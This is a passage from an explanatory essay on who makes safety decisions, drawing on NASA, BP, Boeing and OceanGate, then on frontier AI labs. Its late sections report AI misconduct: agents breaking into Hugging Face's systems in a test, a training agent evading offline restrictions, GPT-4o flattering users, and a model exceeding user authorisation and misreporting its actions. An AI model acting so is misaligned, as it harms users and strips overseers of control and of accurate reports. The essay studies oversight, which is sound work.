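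He also became site manager in June 2010 and ran the plant for about nine months before the tsunami, still knowing of the estimate. There is no well-known record of him pressing for a sea wall in that time, so moving closer to the hazard does not seem to have been enough to change his mind. Experienced people in any post probably find it easier to act on a danger they can see than on one somebody has calculated.

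### What can inquiries show about experience?

Experienced people make nearly all the decisions on rigs, in cockpits and in control rooms, so inquiries would be full of their mistakes even if experience made people safer. Suppose they make 95% of the decisions and are half as likely as novices to make a fatal mistake. They would still make about 90% of the fatal mistakes. To learn whether experience helps, we would also need to know about the crews who met the same problem and dealt with it.

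Inquiries seldom study crews that avoided an accident. The commission on Deepwater Horizon could not say how many other rigs had accepted a doubtful test without an accident, or how often a company man had seen two gauges disagree and stopped work. The 31 failures to monitor or challenge that the NTSB counted have the same limitation, since first officers may also keep quiet on thousands of flights that land safely. Airlines have since put observers in cockpits on ordinary flights to count mistakes and see who catches them, which is a good way to collect the missing information.

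Inquiries also judge decisions already knowing how they turned out. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who did not. The "bladder effect", which the Deepwater Horizon crew used to explain abnormal pressure readings, sounds foolish to anyone who knows that the well blew out. TEPCO's delay in acting on its 2008 tsunami estimate also looks worse in hindsight. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a sea wall designed around that estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, because it was larger and came from a different direction.

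One safeguard is to judge people only by the information they had at the time. By that test, the case against the Macondo crew is still strong, because they were looking at gauges that gave conflicting readings. The case against Rush is also strong, because he had been asked in writing for his go/no-go criteria four years before he died. The case against Yoshida in 2008 is weaker, because he had one alarming calculation and no way to test it.

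Investigators of the same accident can also disagree about what mattered most. The NTSB's finding of probable cause on the Titan begins with OceanGate's inadequate engineering process, adds weak regulation and the misread sensor data as contributing factors, and does not mention how Rush treated his staff. The Coast Guard lists the threat of dismissal among its eight primary causes. A company that read only the NTSB's report might hire better engineers, while one that read only the Coast Guard's might try to make it safer for its existing engineers to speak up.

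Inquiries are still worth reading because, unlike accident counts, they can show how a decision went wrong. A database would record the test at Macondo as a pass followed by a blowout. The testimony shows that the BP men who were supposed to check a driller's work accepted his mistaken explanation. A company that knows this can change who does the checking without waiting for enough blowouts to analyse statistically.

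Occasionally an inquiry also allows a comparison. OceanGate had two damaged hulls under the same chief executive. It eventually scrapped the first after a pilot found a visible crack and a laboratory test confirmed that the hull had weakened. The warning signs for the second hull were a bang and a bend in a graph, and the company kept diving with it.

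## When inquiries asked for more operational or technical experience at the top, what followed?

OceanGate's directors could have restrained Stockton Rush, but at least one of them knew nothing about marine safety when he joined. After earlier disasters, investigators had tried to correct this kind of weakness by asking organisations to put people with operational or technical experience in senior posts. NASA, BP and Boeing all took steps to do so, and all had another serious accident, although BP's came before it had appointed anyone.

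### Astronauts in NASA's management

In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident observed that NASA seemed to have given up its earlier practice of using astronauts as managers. It thought astronauts brought flight experience and "a keen appreciation of operations and flight safety" to management, and urged NASA to encourage them to take more management posts. Senior astronauts had instead asked for a safety organisation independent of the shuttle's managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senior Astronauts Urge Shuttle Safety Agency* (1986). The Commission recommended that as well.

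NASA accepted the advice on astronauts in management, but could fairly say it was already following it. NASA's *Report to the President* (1986) counted astronauts or former astronauts in ten management posts, and about thirty who had been managers at some time during the shuttle programme. Only half of the thirty had worked outside the directorate that managed the astronauts.

A year later, NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* again counted ten, but several of them now had real power. Richard Truly ran all of NASA's space flight. Robert Crippen, who had flown on the first shuttle mission, had the final say over launches and chaired the mission management team, which deals with problems during a flight. Bryan O'Connor chaired a new flight safety panel. NASA also expected that astronauts who returned to flying after working in management would understand the programme better.

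By January 2003 Linda Ham led the mission management team, as Crippen once had. She had directed flights from Mission Control but had never been in space. Former astronauts held other important posts. Frederick Gregory was NASA's deputy administrator, William Readdy headed space flight and O'Connor headed safety. Loren Shriver was deputy manager of the shuttle programme at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations.

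### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven people aboard. About 80 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike the next day when they reviewed film of the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged their first estimates of the foam's size and speed remarkably accurate. The foam was as big as a large cool box and hit the wing at about 500 miles per hour. None of the cameras had a clear view of the damage.

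A group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, the Debris Assessment Team, tried to assess the damage. They used a program called Crater, which engineers had tested with debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest piece tested. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, but nobody knew whether it would do the same with large ones.

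Here, people at the working level lacked experience. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody asked the more experienced analysts in California for help. A few months earlier, the shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase the risk to flights, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

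The team wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures. On the seventh day of the flight Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, asked a military representative, without Ham's permission, to start planning for the pictures. When Ham heard about it, she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and the managers told her they knew of none. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

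A contractor's manager told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers could establish that need only by first showing that the damage was dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures. The investigation board concluded that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof, as Thiokol's managers had done in the Challenger teleconference.

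Even a manager who thought there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the foam had caused fatal damage should have wanted the pictures. Engineers had once estimated the risk of a fatal accident over an entire shuttle flight at 1 in 100, so the foam would have raised that risk by half.

Rodney Rocha, the team's other leader, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. On 24 January, Ham heard a spoken summary of his team's conclusion. The analysis was uncertain but showed no danger to the flight, so she treated the damage as something to repair after landing. The managers had not overruled their engineers on this point. Three days later, a manager at Houston asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed with the conclusion. They all said yes, although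 most of the engineers still wanted pictures.

Ham had also said, according to notes the investigation board obtained, that NASA could do nothing even if the pictures showed damage, but nobody had checked whether that was true. After the accident, the board asked NASA to assume that it had found the hole by the fifth day. NASA calculated that the crew could have made its supplies last until 15 February, and that workers could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. A rescue was therefore possible, although it would have exposed four more astronauts to the same risk from foam, and any delay could have ruined it.

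On 1 February Columbia returned to Earth. Hot gas entered the damaged wing, and the shuttle broke up, killing everyone aboard.

### What the managers who had flown did

Three former astronauts were involved in deciding whether to have the shuttle photographed, but none of them got pictures taken. A mission log recorded Shriver and two other managers as saying the Air Force did not need to look at the shuttle. O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. A week later the military offered to help. Readdy accepted only on the condition that taking the pictures did not interfere with anything else, because the mission management team had already decided that the foam was not a danger.

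These men had ridden a shuttle back through the atmosphere, and they knew the crew. But the decision depended on whether foam could damage the carbon panels along the edge of the wing, which they could not have learned from flying.

O'Connor did better before the launch. Foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster in October 2002. At the review before the next flight, the tank's managers argued that foam had never been a safety problem. O'Connor asked for an assessment of the hazard, according to an email that the investigation board published. The reviewers insisted on calling foam an "accepted risk" instead but still approved the flight, and the deadline for finding the cause slipped until after Columbia's mission.

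His office was also in a weak position to challenge the shuttle programme. The programme paid for its own safety staff, who could not carry out detailed analyses independently. At Houston one person advised the programme on safety and also reviewed it on behalf of headquarters, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office in 1986, and NASA had set one up, but seventeen years later the office still relied on the programme for money and information. O'Connor had the experience the Commission wanted, but he had no engineers of his own who could tell him if the programme was wrong.

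The managers did listen to Calvin Schomburg, an experienced engineer whom they regarded as an expert on the heat shield. He told them early on that the foam had caused only minor damage and that they did not need pictures. Schomburg knew about tiles, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked where his expertise ended. Kahneman and Klein warned about this kind of confidence outside a person's own field. "Deference to expertise" is also harder to practise than it sounds, because the managers thought they were doing it.

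The people with the most recent operational experience were aboard Columbia, and Mission Control told them about the foam strike mainly in case a reporter asked. A flight director wrote to the commander and pilot that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning". One of the crew, David Brown, had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of the film. The board thought he had probably taken more, which might have shown the missing foam, but nobody asked him for it.

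An astronaut in Ham's position might have acted differently. Crippen, for example, might have found it harder to dismiss a question about whether a crew could get home. But Shriver had commanded shuttles and agreed with Ham, and all of them were working in an organisation that had flown the shuttle 112 times and had repeatedly seen foam come off. They were also under pressure to meet a launch date of 19 February 2004 for a part of the space station, and NASA headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

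### An independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against expecting new people to solve NASA's problems, since people may not notice how an organisation shapes their choices. Its main organisational remedy was to take certain decisions away from the shuttle's managers, whatever their background.

The board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. Under the proposal printed by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal, own the hazard reporting system, and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly.

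The shuttle's existing waivers show why the board cared about this. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 parts it listed as ones whose failure could be especially serious. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Putting an astronaut in charge would do little about this unless he or she also had engineers to help and time to read thousands of old documents.

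The board's main examples of this arrangement were the nuclear navy and its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets had failed on 2.9% of launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The difference can't all be attributed to the checks, since the Air Force may also have bought more mature rockets and spent more on each one.

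The authority would have had little operational experience and mostly did not need it, because refusing a waiver requires knowing the standard, the reason for it and how the part fails. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) dealt with operational skill separately, by asking NASA to train the mission management team for highly uncertain emergencies that could kill a crew. This was sensible, because Ham's team had little practice with this kind of problem and had met only five times in sixteen days, although the rules required it to meet daily.

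NASA had to produce a plan for an independent technical authority before it could fly the shuttle again, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also asked for yearly progress reports to Congress. In 2003 NASA opened an engineering and safety centre that could do its own tests and analyses. Its first director was Ralph Roe, one of the three managers who had said there was no need for pictures of Columbia. NASA then made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. But in 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of that authority to the engineering departments at NASA's centres. These departments were outside the shuttle programme, but they were not the single body, funded from headquarters, that the board had described.

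The change made some difference to how people objected. In June 2006, at the review before the second flight after Columbia, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recorded votes against launching because they thought foam could still come off one part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not press further, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

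O'Connor had the same flying experience and the same job in 2003 and 2006. In 2003 he deferred to the shuttle's managers in a conversation that few people knew about, and in 2006 he said no in a formal vote and the head of NASA had to answer him. Seven people had died in between, so he might have objected in 2006 under any system. But by then NASA expected him to give his own view, and everyone knew who had taken the risk.

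The flight record can't tell us whether either set of reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA lost one shuttle in the 25 flights up to Challenger and one in the next 88. If the two losses had fallen at random among those 113 flights, the chance that at least one would be in the first 25 is

1 − (88/113 × 87/112) ≈ 40%.

The record up to Columbia could therefore easily have occurred even if the 1986 reforms had changed nothing, though it also fits a large improvement. After Columbia, the shuttle made 22 more flights without a loss. Even if the risk of loss had been 1 in 50 on each flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been 64%.

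### BP after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which spilled out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that an experienced supervisor had left on the morning of the accident because of a family emergency. Nobody with the right knowledge replaced him, although BP's own rules called for such a person during a start-up. One operator was left to watch the controls of three units. The CSB linked this partly to cost cuts that BP's senior managers had ordered years before.

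In 2007 the CSB recommended that BP add a non-executive director (a board member who does not help run the company) with experience of refinery operations and process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The aim was for at least one director to be able to tell whether the executives' reports on these dangers made sense.

BP had also set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, at the CSB's urging. It reported in January 2007 on all five of BP's US refineries. The Baker Panel thought BP's leaders had not made process safety a core value and had relied too much on injury rates to measure safety. They had given refinery managers a lot of freedom without making clear what they expected on process safety, and BP had not defined how much executives and refinery managers needed to know about it. The directors had relied on what executives told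 them, which the panel found was far from the real state of the refineries.

BP accepted the panel's recommendations and appointed a panel member, Duane Wilson, as an independent expert to monitor the refineries and report to the board. This gave the directors some of the knowledge the CSB wanted them to have, but Wilson was not a director and his role did not cover oil wells. Tony Hayward became chief executive that May and promised to focus on safety "like a laser".

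The Deepwater Horizon blowout followed in April 2010. Frank Bowman joined BP's board that November, over three and a half years after the CSB's recommendation. He was a retired admiral who had run Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. He had served on the Baker Panel, so he already knew a good deal about BP's problems, but he had spent his career with reactors and had not run a refinery.

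BP's case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an experienced director prevents accidents, because the director arrived after the accident. It does show how slowly a company can act on such a recommendation, even though a director's pay is trivial for an oil company and BP had plenty of retired refinery managers in its industry to choose from.

I doubt that one more director would have prevented the blowout. A non-executive director attends a limited number of meetings a year and would not have heard about a pressure test on a rig. Over three years, the director might have asked whether BP had a standard procedure for interpreting such tests, or whom a company man was supposed to call. Either question could have helped, but a director chosen for knowledge of refineries would probably have asked about refineries first.

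Hayward had started at BP as a geologist on drilling rigs, so in 2010 the company already had a chief executive with drilling experience. It got little protection from his experience, or from that of the four managers who were visiting the rig on the day of the blowout.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, already had technical experience, as an engineer who had spent his whole career at the company.

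Boeing's board asked a committee of its members to review how the company designed and built aircraft, and made several changes in the autumn of 2019. It created a permanent aerospace safety committee, and the company set up a central product safety organisation. Engineers would now report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of the business they worked in, who were also responsible for costs and schedules. The board also decided to consider safety experience when choosing new directors. In October it appointed John Richardson to the board, a retired admiral who, like Bowman, had directed Naval Reactors.

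This response was broader and much quicker than BP's. The change in reporting lines was also meant to give engineers some of the independence that investigators had wanted at NASA.

In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress and appointed by the FAA published its review of Boeing's safety culture, after interviewing more than 250 people. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety, and procedures that many staff found confusing. Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder, but not impossible, for managers to interfere with or retaliate against the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The panel also thought pilots had too little input into aircraft design, a problem that adding an admiral to the board did not solve. This was a serious criticism after two accidents in which pilots had faced a system they did not understand.

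By then Boeing had had another accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737 MAX a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The people aboard had only minor injuries, but a passenger sitting beside the panel could easily have been killed.

The NTSB finished its investigation in June 2025. The aircraft's body had arrived at Boeing's factory with faulty rivets near the door plug. Workers removed four bolts to open the plug so that others could repair the rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody had made the record that should have triggered an inspection. The aircraft made about 150 flights before the plug came off. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA's checks on the company.

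The factory had lost many experienced workers, and their replacements often knew much less about building aircraft. According to the investigation, only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever opened a door plug, and he was on holiday when his colleagues opened this one.

Anyone who asks can easily spot a team that depends on one person in this way. If each worker is away one working day in ten and only one knows the job, nobody is there to do it properly on 10% of days. If three people know it and their days off are independent, that falls to 0.1%. Boeing could have trained two more people for far less than it spent on reorganising its engineers.

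We can't fairly conclude from the door plug accident that the 2019 reforms failed. They were mostly about how Boeing designs aircraft, and the plug came off because of how Boeing built one. Boeing did fix the software that caused the crashes, and we can't know what would have happened without the reforms. The pandemic also began a few months after the reforms, and Boeing lost many of its workers as a result. But the accident shows that experience at the top can't make up for losing it on the factory floor. Even a director who has spent forty years around reactors won't know that the only person who knows how to open a door plug is on holiday unless someone tells them, and reports to the board are unlikely to mention it.

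### Hiring an admiral and copying the nuclear navy

BP and Boeing each recruited a director from Naval Reactors, whose safety record makes the choice easy to understand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the US nuclear navy had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the annual risk of an accident had been 1 in 1,800 per reactor, the chance of such a record would have been only about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower.

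But the organisation's practices also contributed to its record. As the investigation board described them, the director serves for at least eight years, so he is still in charge when the results of his decisions appear. Key headquarters staff regularly take posts in the field. The organisation records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to waive one twenty years later can find out what it was for. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, the organisation's leaders are expected to look for objections themselves. Technical staff, rather than a separate safety office, are responsible for safety.

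A company that appoints a former director of Naval Reactors gets one part-time board member who knows how such a system works and can tell the executives what theirs lacks. The appointment does not automatically give the company the same system. The former director may also have held the post only briefly. Bowman held it for eight years, but Richardson left after less than three to become head of the Navy.

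BP and Boeing could have copied some of these practices without having an admiral in charge. For instance, either could have required senior managers to spend a few months every few years at a refinery or in a factory, as Naval Reactors does with its headquarters staff. That would have kept their knowledge of the work more current than Hayward's was in 2010, nearly three decades after he started on the rigs.

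## Who makes safety decisions in frontier AI companies now?

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make go/no-go decisions about whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let employees use it for practical work, and whether to release it. No regulator licenses the people who make these decisions, as the NRC licenses those who direct reactor crews, so the companies have largely decided for themselves who makes them.

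The closest equivalent to operational experience in this industry is having trained frontier models, or having tested and monitored them in use. Nobody has had long to gain it. Someone who had worked on ChatGPT since OpenAI launched it in November 2022 would have had about four years' experience by the end of 2026. The models changed every few months in that time, whereas an airline captain can expect next year's aircraft to handle much like this year's.

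### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, gives three groups a role in safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the leadership's decisions. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final go/no-go decision, and the board could reverse it.

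Sam Altman, the chief executive, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so the group has less power than an airline dispatcher, who can ground a flight by declining to sign. Altman's background is mostly managerial. He dropped out of a computer science degree to found a company and later ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

The board committee has more technical knowledge than many boards. In 2025 its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up in 2024 but left a few months later. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee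 had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal duties. The framework makes one company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The Safety Advisory Group, the executives and several senior officers, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, may propose changes to the framework. A researcher who thought a rule was too weak would need to persuade one of them to propose a change. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

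Under its framework, OpenAI handles the burden of proof better than Thiokol's managers did before Challenger. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It must also withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI calls the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold a "holistic judgment", so two people could reach different answers from the same test results. It therefore matters a good deal who makes the judgement and what they want to happen next.

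### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the main decisions were made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of making the policy work. Before going ahead with a model that might be dangerous, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to choose a majority of the directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, also lists this escalation for high-risk cases.

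Telling a board about a decision is different from asking its permission. If the trust objected, it could change the board, and the new board could replace the chief executive, but that would take much longer than releasing a model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so some of these details may no longer apply.

Both of Anthropic's decision-makers had worked on the technology themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, is a theoretical physicist who did influential work on how models improve as they grow. He was also Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder. He was well qualified to judge a model's capabilities, but he had more reason than an outsider to want the research to continue. The policy let staff report breaches anonymously, and reports about the Responsible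 Scaling Officer went to the board.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies more on committees. According to the same comparison, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the company's response. The policy lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it leaves open which has the final say. In 2025 Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer and an engineer by training, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Having several councils may make it easier for staff with a concern to find a sympathetic one, but it may also make it easier for managers to shop around for approval, as local units at the oil and gas company shopped around for advice.

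Meta's 2025 framework set levels of risk at which the company would stop developing a model or would not release it, but someone still has to judge which level a model has reached. xAI planned in its 2025 framework to name a person responsible for each main kind of risk. That makes it easier to know whom to ask, though it does not by itself give that person authority to stop a release.

### The GPT-4o update

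On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and too readily endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and the following week it published an account of what had gone wrong.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test for. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than what it called the testers' subjective impressions, and launched the update. It later said that this was the wrong call. OpenAI used "we" throughout its account and did not say who made the decision.

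The testers were like the neonatal nurses who could tell an infant was becoming ill before they could say how they knew. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the testers' unease deserved some weight, because people who talk to models all day get a lot of practice at noticing when one behaves unusually. They would have had much less practice at predicting how the change would affect millions of users.

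The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like flattery. Suppose that 1 update in 20 has a serious fault of this kind, and that users like the faulty updates as much as the sound ones. Their approval then tells the company nothing about the fault. If testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a fault from 5% to

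(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%.

The update would probably still be fine, but a 21% chance of a serious fault is worth a few more days of testing. The company could have used those days to interview the testers and turn their impression into something it could measure.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the measured results looked good. This gave testers more influence, but not a veto.

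### Two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules.

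OpenAI said that a significant number of other jobs involving Astra, its newest family of models, would also remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. It planned to move safety and alignment research to the new systems first. (Alignment research aims to make models behave as people intend.) This was sensible, because a pause also delays work to make the models safer. Deciding which work should restart first requires knowledge of both the research and the company's resources, so managers can contribute a lot to the decision.

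The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an automatic alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Staff may have spent that time working out what had happened, or finding someone with the authority to stop an expensive run. A sailor on a carrier's flight deck would have been expected to stop first and discuss it afterwards. That approach would suit training too, because engineers regularly save copies of a model as it trains and can usually resume from the last one. An unnecessary stop therefore wastes time and money but seldom destroys the work.

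OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). This is a high standard, but OpenAI decides when it has met it. By contrast, after some earthquakes a nuclear company must satisfy the NRC before restarting a reactor.

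OpenAI announced both pauses as decisions of the company, and it is not publicly known who ordered them. Altman probably approved them, given his position, but the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended them, or the board committee may have insisted. The answer matters for judging how well OpenAI's system works. If the committee forced a reluctant chief executive to pause, the board is a real check on him. If Altman chose to pause on his own, the episode shows he was willing to stop in September 2026, but a later chief executive might not be.

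Altman has since defended the pause in public. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay describes the September pause as a real competitive setback and says that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A plant director who orders a shutdown usually knows how much production will be lost, but OpenAI's leaders also had to guess how far their competitors would get during the pause.

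### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra was not the model involved in the incident eight days earlier. Researchers had raised concerns about Astra during internal testing. It was more persistent than its predecessor but worse at staying within what users had authorised, and its reports to them of what it had done were not always accurate.

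Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Her job and her knowledge of the test results suggest that she had a large part in the decision, but the published reports do not say who made it or whether anyone in the company argued for a release.

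Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the researchers had test results to support their concerns about Astra 6.1, so the leadership did not have to choose between experts and figures. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting, because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Altman described the decision to pull the model on television as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, safety and commercial interests mostly favoured the same decision. A harder test for the leadership would be a model that customers loved and only the researchers distrusted, which is closer to what happened with GPT-4o.

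The shelved release shows that researchers' objections can reach the people who decide before a planned launch. We cannot infer from it how often such objections succeed, because a company is more likely to publicise the warnings it heeded than those it overruled. Someone who read only OpenAI's announcements would not learn of any launch that went ahead over a researcher's objection and caused no visible harm.

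### Who signs off a training run?

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

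According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines call for approval by senior leaders and list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also provide for dissent through premortems, an exercise Klein devised to get people to voice doubts about a plan. Jakub Pachocki, who became chief scientist in 2024, had led the development of OpenAI's GPT-4, so he had plenty of hands-on experience of training models.

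If all three must agree, the head of safety can stop a run. That is more power than the Safety Advisory Group has under the *Preparedness Framework*, where leadership can reject its advice. The other two are responsible for research, and would have to explain a long delay to the people waiting for the model. They probably understand the run better than anyone else in the company, so it makes sense to require their agreement, but their signatures are not an independent check. The head of safety is not fully independent either if he or she answers to the same chief executive.

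The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or their release to the public. They do recommend that a serious alert reach someone on call and automatically pause the run. The run would then stop without a human decision, and people would decide whether to restart it. This might have saved much of the two and a half hours on 20 September, unless frequent false alarms had led staff to turn the automatic pause off.

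OpenAI says it has also set clearer rules for when to escalate concerns. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to outside customers. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee.

The word "may" leaves some discretion over which cases go further. A company can't send every small update to its board, so someone has to decide which ones are serious enough. Mulloy had to make that judgement about the O-rings before Challenger, and got it wrong. The decision would depend less on one manager's sense of what is important if a rule sent certain cases upwards automatically, such as any in which a member of the safety staff objects in writing.

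OpenAI has also arranged for four outside organisations that study or test AI models to examine its work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). They will have access to some unreleased models and internal records, and can talk to the researchers involved. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The article says the assessors will investigate and report, but does not mention any power to halt a run or a release. Their role is similar to that of Duane Wilson, the expert who monitored BP's refineries and reported to its board.

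Some people doubt that OpenAI's staff can use these procedures freely. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also blames the company's culture. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. No court has yet tested Bonta's claims, and Robinson's account is one person's view, though he was close to the work.

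### What the law and the White House accord require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most specific about who should do what inside a company. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, companies should assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing how the company manages them, managing them directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The Code suggests a board committee for oversight. Executives in charge of research or products can manage the risks their own work creates, but the executive who supports and monitors them, such as a chief risk officer, should not also run research or product development. This is close to the separation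 that Monteiro and colleagues wanted in the oil and gas company. However, the Code doesn't require that executive to have the power to stop a release, so it does not create an independent technical authority.

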